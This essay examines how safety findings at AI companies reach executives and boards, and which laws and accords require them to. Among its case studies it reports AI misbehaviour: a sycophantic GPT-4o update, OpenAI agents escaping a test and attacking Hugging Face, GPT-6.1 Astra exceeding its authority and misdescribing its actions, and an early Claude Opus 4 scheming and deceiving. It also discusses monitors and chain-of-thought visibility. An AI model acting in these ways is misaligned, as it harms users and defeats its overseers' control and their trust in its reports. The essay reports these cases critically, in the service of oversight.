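Anthropic justifies this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer could no longer do useful safety research. It said in the policy that this had not yet happened. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk when it considers the industry's overall risk to be high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much this affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the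 Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, which is a real check. But management can avoid all these requirements if it concludes that the overall risk is not high.

Critics think such clauses make safety promises worthless under pressure. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote that the company was signalling that nothing it said about AI safety was "carved in stone", Goldman and Kahn report. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. GovAI objects to Anthropic's change because a pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, while a report of high risk from a company that carries on would get much less attention. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should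 push harder for regulation.

GovAI still prefers the new policy to an old promise that it doubted Anthropic would keep. If Anthropic had retained both the promise to pause and the exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to understate the risk its own models added. GovAI's preference seems right, provided that the company reports the absolute risk before its competitors' behaviour. A board can disagree with an executive who says, "The risk is high and we should go ahead because stopping alone would not reduce it." It has much less chance to disagree if the executive has already reframed this as "our risk is low".

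### Overruling advice without discounting it

Executives may have good reasons not to follow their safety team's advice. They may know about a safeguard that the team didn't test or a customer who urgently needs the model. A team that studies attacks may give too little weight to defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix security flaws. Delay can also carry risks. The team's forecasts may have been too pessimistic ten times in a row, or it may have asked for a month's delay when its evidence supports a week. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the decision because someone has to weigh these considerations.

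An executive who weighs a finding accepts it as the team stated it and then explains why something else matters more. An executive who discounts it changes the finding until it no longer stands in the way. The chief executive who released Larch to everyone in March, against advice, could have written either of these notes:

> The safety team's concerns are largely theoretical, because Larch never took over the test network. Similar models are already on the market. Overall risk is low, so we will release as planned.

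> The team thinks there is about a 30% chance that Larch can take over a small company's network, and has had only two days to find out. I accept that. I am releasing Larch anyway because a competitor launched on Tuesday, and its model stole passwords in 14 of 40 runs on our test, compared with six for Larch. A ten-day delay would therefore protect few people. The team still disagrees. If Larch takes over the network in any of the next 100 runs, we will restrict it the same day. I have sent this note to the board.

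The second decision might be wrong, because attackers might be able to do more with both models than with one. But the directors can see the team's estimate, check the comparison with the competitor, and find out later whether the chief executive kept the promise about the next 100 runs.

Executives can also test themselves by imagining the opposite result. If 40 failures are enough to show that Larch is safe, then 40 successes after the same two days of work would be enough to show that it is dangerous. An executive who would ask for more tests in the second case is using two standards of proof.

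The simplest check is to show the people who did the work how the executive has described it and ask whether the description is accurate, even if they disagree with the decision. At Thiokol, the managers could have recommended a launch and told NASA that their engineers still opposed it. Hardy had said that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so he might have wanted to know that its engineers and managers disagreed.

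## What happened when AI company staff took findings to their leaders?

OpenAI's former directors say that, like the NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch, they missed important facts about safety approvals. They say they learned some of these facts only by chance.

### What OpenAI's board heard about GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Major releases had to go through the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting of OpenAI's own board that winter. Sam Altman told the directors that the joint panel had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

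Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without the panel's approval. According to Hagey, an employee told a director about this in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in the meeting. In 2024, when the New York Times asked about the tests, Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in them. It later confirmed that it had used an early version and that the panel had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

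Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Hagey gives a similar account of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and adds that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said this.

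Another witness, the former director Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes her evidence harder to dismiss as hostility.

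OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full review. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his directors.

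It is unclear whether Altman misled the board deliberately or was careless about which approvals had come through. In either case, Toner needed the panel's own record, and she got it because she asked. Under OpenAI's current framework, directors still have to ask for such records.

### Google's reviewers and the launch of Bard

In March 2023, Google was about to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the next month that two of the company's reviewers had assessed the risks and recommended blocking the launch. Its sources said that Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed Google's AI products, removed that recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks.

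Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be largely true. Gennai may have lengthened the list of risks and still weakened the warning, because a busy executive could skim a long list but would probably notice "we recommend blocking the launch". Google's leaders were entitled to overrule the two reviewers, but they may not have known they were doing so if the document no longer contained the reviewers' recommendation.

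### Good metrics and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May it published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes the evidence its leaders had before the launch.

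Most of that evidence was favourable. The update did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had also discussed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured it. The company chose to trust the figures over its testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

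The figures were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the training probably made the model more agreeable. The trial with users then measured whether people liked the result, so flattery could have produced a good score, while the testers were judging something the figures did not measure.

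Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI's review, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But in November 2025 the New York Times reported that members of the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate users, and had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If so, the leaders had more specific information than the review suggests.

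OpenAI changed its launch rules in response. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

The company didn't say how much unease would be enough to stop a launch, and a team that blocked every model that felt slightly odd might never release one. Testers can make the decision easier by quickly measuring what worries them. Someone who thinks a model flatters people could give the old and new versions fifty terrible business plans and count how often each version praises them. This might take an afternoon, and it would give the executive a figure to weigh against the other results.

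### Emails about monitoring

In 2026, employees warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, revealed warnings that two employees had emailed to top executives. The newspaper had seen the messages. According to the text of the article carried by DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that leaders either dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

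OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it was still improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster". In the remarks The New York Times quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of emails. The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as its article acknowledges.

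OpenAI's earlier explanation, that it had underestimated the model, may be true, but it is incomplete if executives also knew that staff considered the monitoring inadequate. In a letter to Altman on 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress pointed out that OpenAI's August reply to them about the Hugging Face attack did not mention the employees' warnings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The members asked for answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

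Better monitoring might have helped. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was easier than catching a live attack, because the engineers who built the monitors already knew about this one. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, but they would have had plenty of time to switch off the test.

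The article doesn't name the executives who answered the emails or describe exactly what the two employees asked for. It isn't clear whether Altman or any director heard about the employees' warning, or whether it covered the test that went wrong. Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

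Stuckey's reaction to a different warning shows how a leader can unintentionally discourage people from reporting problems. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. "We just felt like they were angry at us," said Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for reporting the flaw.

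More about what happened may come out in court. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before it, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Bonta's lawyers will need to work out which, because OpenAI's leaders could only have ignored signs that someone had noticed. The complaint also alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and has withheld details about these incidents.

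IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Unlike the people who wrote the emails, the three had spoken openly about their concerns, and at least one of them had reached the board.

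Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI's staff read this reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some possible new designs would let a model think for longer while writing down less. Balesni and some colleagues worried about losing this way to check what models are doing, and by August they had written a proposal that AI companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack, told colleagues he feared that METR would get too little access.

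On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". While looking for the source of a suspected leak, the company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny being the source.

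The researchers wrote about what they had been told on the social network X and in a letter to OpenAI. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports several of their accounts.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | This was part of his job, and nobody gave him details or anything in writing |
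| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss his proposal and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI gives a different account. Its research leaders wrote in a note on 9 October, which Financial Express published in full, that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had mentioned, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself the problem.

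The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep models' reasoning readable, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside organisations. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations.

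Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say they don't know what it was. Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons to say little about former employees. It is also possible that the three broke a rule and executives punished them more harshly because they were critics. To test this, directors could ask how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages or opened emails by mistake. The Safety and Security Committee received the letter, but it isn't publicly known whether it has looked into the dismissals.

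In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he had annoyed management by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. The two disputes don't prove retaliation, since any company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people over leaks.

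One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The assessors may still get less access than Altman promised in September, when he said it would resemble an employee's. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa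 por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

### A launch that test results stopped

Three days before it dismissed the researchers, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's tests had shown that the model sometimes continued past its assigned task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions to users inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations that OpenAI has not named.

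Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the engineers had faced a trade-off. They had made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model may also be more willing to ignore its limits. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

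Nearly everything the public knows about this decision comes from OpenAI. The company hasn't said who made it, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether anyone argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. News reports differ on whether OpenAI has abandoned the model or only postponed it.

Several things probably made this finding easier to accept than the testers' unease about GPT-4o. The safety team could show that the new model was measurably worse than the old one. The problems also mattered commercially, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a strong model. After a summer of incidents, another failure would have been unusually damaging. The decision shows that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but because the testers had figures this time, it remains unclear whether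 the company would keep its 2025 promise to stop a launch on their judgement alone.

The previous model can also be a low standard. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was itself more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. If each new model only has to match the one before it, a company can approve a series of slightly worse models without failing its own test. A fixed limit on, for example, the share of test runs in which a model exceeds its authority would prevent this.

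### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Less is known about how findings reached leaders at these companies, and some of the best evidence about Meta concerns product rules rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit. Safety staff had warned in 2024 that Meta's AI companions could have sexual conversations with minors. According to notes from a meeting that year, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

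The evidence about xAI is thinner. The same month, after people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real women and children, CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff in a meeting about restrictions on the image tool. Three members of the small safety team announced around that time that they were leaving. CNN relied on an unnamed source for its account of the meeting, and it isn't clear what the safety staff had told Musk beforehand.

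Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against using it, even within Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived people so often. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. The report shows that the warning reached the company and that it responded, but Apollo's advice covered only the early version, so readers have to rely mostly on Anthropic's word that the fix worked.

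### Which warnings become public

These cases can't show how often AI companies listen to their safety staff, because ignored warnings are more likely to become public. Suppose staff raise 100 serious warnings, and leaders act on 80 and ignore 20. If half of the ignored warnings become public, but only one in forty of the others, the public will hear about ten warnings that leaders ignored and two that they acted on. Leaders will seem to ignore five out of six warnings, when they actually ignore one in five.

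The figures are invented, but there is good reason to expect a difference of this kind. An employee whose warning led to another month of testing has no reason to call a reporter. If nothing goes wrong afterward, nobody can be sure the extra month prevented anything. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model for safety reasons. Such cases may be rarer in the news than in practice, since a company that fixes a problem before announcing a model doesn't have to cancel anything publicly.

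Sometimes a cautious decision becomes public only because it later looks like a mistake. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's executives had turned down two researchers who wanted to release a chatbot, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The story was newsworthy because OpenAI had since released ChatGPT, and Google seemed to have missed its chance.

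The record can also make companies look better than they are. If a leader ignores a warning and no harm follows, nobody has a reason to look for the warning. The two OpenAI employees emailed their warnings months before the Hugging Face attack, and the public learned of those emails only afterwards. Companies also choose which good decisions to publicise, and OpenAI announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference.

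Selection also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because more has gone wrong there, at least in public. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's models accounted for the largest known number of worrying incidents. But Musk's lawsuit also put OpenAI's former executives under oath, and an unusual number of former employees have spoken publicly. A company may have no leaks because its leaders listen or because its staff are too frightened to talk.

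Directors can avoid much of this problem inside their own company. If staff record each serious warning on the day someone raises it, along with who received it and what they decided, the board can pick ten at random every quarter and ask what happened to each one. The sample would include warnings that leaders acted on and those they ignored without harm, which reporters seldom hear about. It would still miss warnings that staff never raised.

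## What do laws and public accords require leaders to be told?

The main Californian and European rules for frontier models require companies to report mostly to governments and the public, so a company could comply without ever showing its directors a test result. In the United States, directors' duty to keep themselves informed comes mainly from older company law, which judges developed in cases about medical kickbacks, food safety and aircraft safety.

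### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds all five companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

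The full text of the chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for risk into four roles. A company can choose its own arrangement, but the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, will presume that this one is good enough:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A board committee or another independent body |
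| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Giving the board assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The assurance role gives directors a source of information other than the executives who want to launch a model. But the assurance covers whether the company's processes are adequate. The Code doesn't entitle directors to the test results or specify how often they should receive the assurance.

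The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code's structures might conflict with those that companies already have. For example, under the Code's standard arrangement, the OpenAI vice-president who runs both research and safety could not also be the executive who monitors risk, so OpenAI would have to give that role to someone else or justify a different structure.

The AI Office is entitled to far more detail than the directors. By the time a company releases a model in the EU, it must normally give the office a Model Report, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and how it decided to go ahead. It must include all relevant test results and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For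 each relevant test, it must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only reassuring ones.

For its most capable models, the company must update the Model Report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. It must also update the report whenever something seriously undermines its case for safety. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Directors who want better information could start by asking for the full report, which their staff have already written.

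Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A company has two days to tell the AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that takes three months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did in 2026, could therefore still meet the deadline, although its poor tracking might break another part of the Code.

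A Model Report is a much weaker check if nobody at the AI Office has time to question it. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs worried about what would happen to this information. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

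These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to one incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publicly summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets them redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

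Companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or large-scale harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into a system but nobody was hurt, the incident might not count, whereas the EU's Code explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

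Only one provision mentions directors. It requires a large developer to have an anonymous internal channel through which staff who work on these risks can report serious dangers or violations of the law. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone whom a report accuses. A director may therefore read a complaint about a test without ever receiving the test results. The provision covers only reports made through the channel. Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives warnings about monitoring, and the law would not have required the company to forward those emails to its directors.

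The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, delaying the model Larch by ten days would cost its company $20 million, so an executive who considered only the money might prefer to pay the penalty.

But SB 53 is stronger than this comparison suggests, because it requires a company to follow its own published framework. If the company promises there that directors will see every major test report, failing to send one breaks the law. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. If the company announced that Larch posed no such risk when its safety team couldn't rule out a 1 in 170 chance of severe harm, the attorney general could use the team's estimate as evidence against the company. This gives executives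 a reason to read such estimates carefully, but it may also give lawyers a reason to keep them out of written records.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic model as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws were weeks from taking effect.

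| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

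Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a compliance audit for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have access to all necessary materials and no financial interest in the developer. The first audits are due from 2028. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state, according to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

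Like Anthropic's yearly procedural check, this audit covers compliance, and directors might not learn from it whether a model is safe. They should still ask for the full report, because the published version may leave out the most sensitive problems.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Congress could override all three laws, but it does not appear to have done so.

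### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is the only one of these recent laws and accords that clearly provides for a board committee to receive reports from the people who check a company's safeguards, but it is also the only one with no legal force.

The signatories committed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The first is a set of controls on what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including some meant to stop them from hacking other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses them. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

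Directors who received all these reports could compare them. If the internal team reported that monitoring worked but the outside auditor reported that it had missed four attacks in ten, the committee would know to ask about the discrepancy. SB 53 gives directors nothing similar, and the EU's Code does not specify what form their assurance must take.

But the accord leaves out most of the details that would make these reports reliable. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter standards, but her objection is sound. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't specify a common testing method either.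 It also doesn't appear to set a schedule for reports to the board. The accord needs to define "independent" for the committee itself too, because at Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

Zuckerberg, the heads of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed Trump's AI accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

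Since signing the accord, the companies have done the most on outside assessment. OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, though Altman had promised outsiders access before he and his rivals went to the White House. No signatory appears to have announced a new board committee in response to the accord, or published what an existing committee receives. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, but they do not appear to have published any.

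### Caremark and the duty to be informed

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide much of what their directors must do to stay informed.

The leading case concerned Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach ten years later. Directors break this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

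In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court applied this to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people had died in 2015 after eating products contaminated with listeria bacteria. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received several positive tests for listeria, but the minutes of board meetings showed no sign that they had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

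Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that government inspectors visited its factories, but the court found this insufficient. Food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and contact between managers and inspectors did not show that the board had tried to oversee food safety. The same reasoning suggests that an AI company can't rely on its Model Reports to the AI Office as proof that its directors were informed.

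### The Boeing decision

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their main claim.

Boeing's board had audit and finance committees but none directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee focused on financial risks. The board did not regularly discuss safety, and management was not required to report on it at set intervals. Executives sent occasional updates that mentioned safety but dealt mostly with production and sales. Employees had complained internally about pressure to put the schedule ahead of safety, but the board had no channel to receive such complaints.

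The directors did not discuss the first crash together for more than three weeks, and their first call about it was optional. Zurn found that they had treated the crash as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The second crash came four months after the first.

Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true, as judges do at this stage. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with relevant safety experience and create an ombudsperson position to hear concerns from certain employees.

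Boeing's engineers and managers produced plenty of safety information, and the company reported to a federal regulator, but this didn't help the directors because the information had no regular route to the board. An AI company's board would be in a similar position if it received launch dates and revenue forecasts every quarter but heard about failed safety tests only when an executive chose to mention them. OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to defend because OpenAI has a safety committee and Anthropic must send its Risk Reports to its board.

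### What officers must pass upward

Corporate officers have a duty of oversight too. Shareholders of McDonald's sued David Fairhurst, its former global head of human resources, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023 the Delaware judge Travis Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run, and must deal with serious warning signs or report them upward. An officer may also have to report a danger outside their own area if it is serious enough.

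Under the ruling, a company could sue its head of safety personally if they are a corporate officer and knowingly hide a serious safety failure from the chief executive and the board, such as the filter meant to block bioweapon requests having been off for months. Fear of a lawsuit might offset some of the pressure to soften bad findings. It would have less effect on an ordinary tester, who isn't a corporate officer. The ruling also wouldn't cover an honest misjudgement, because the duty is to act in good faith.

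In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings, for example by firing Fairhurst and starting new training. The duty requires directors to respond to a problem, but not to solve it completely.

### How hard are these claims to win?

Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Carelessness alone does not make directors liable. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which usually means showing that directors knew they were failing to do their job. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they also have to show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. Judges dismiss most of these cases early, and those that survive usually settle.

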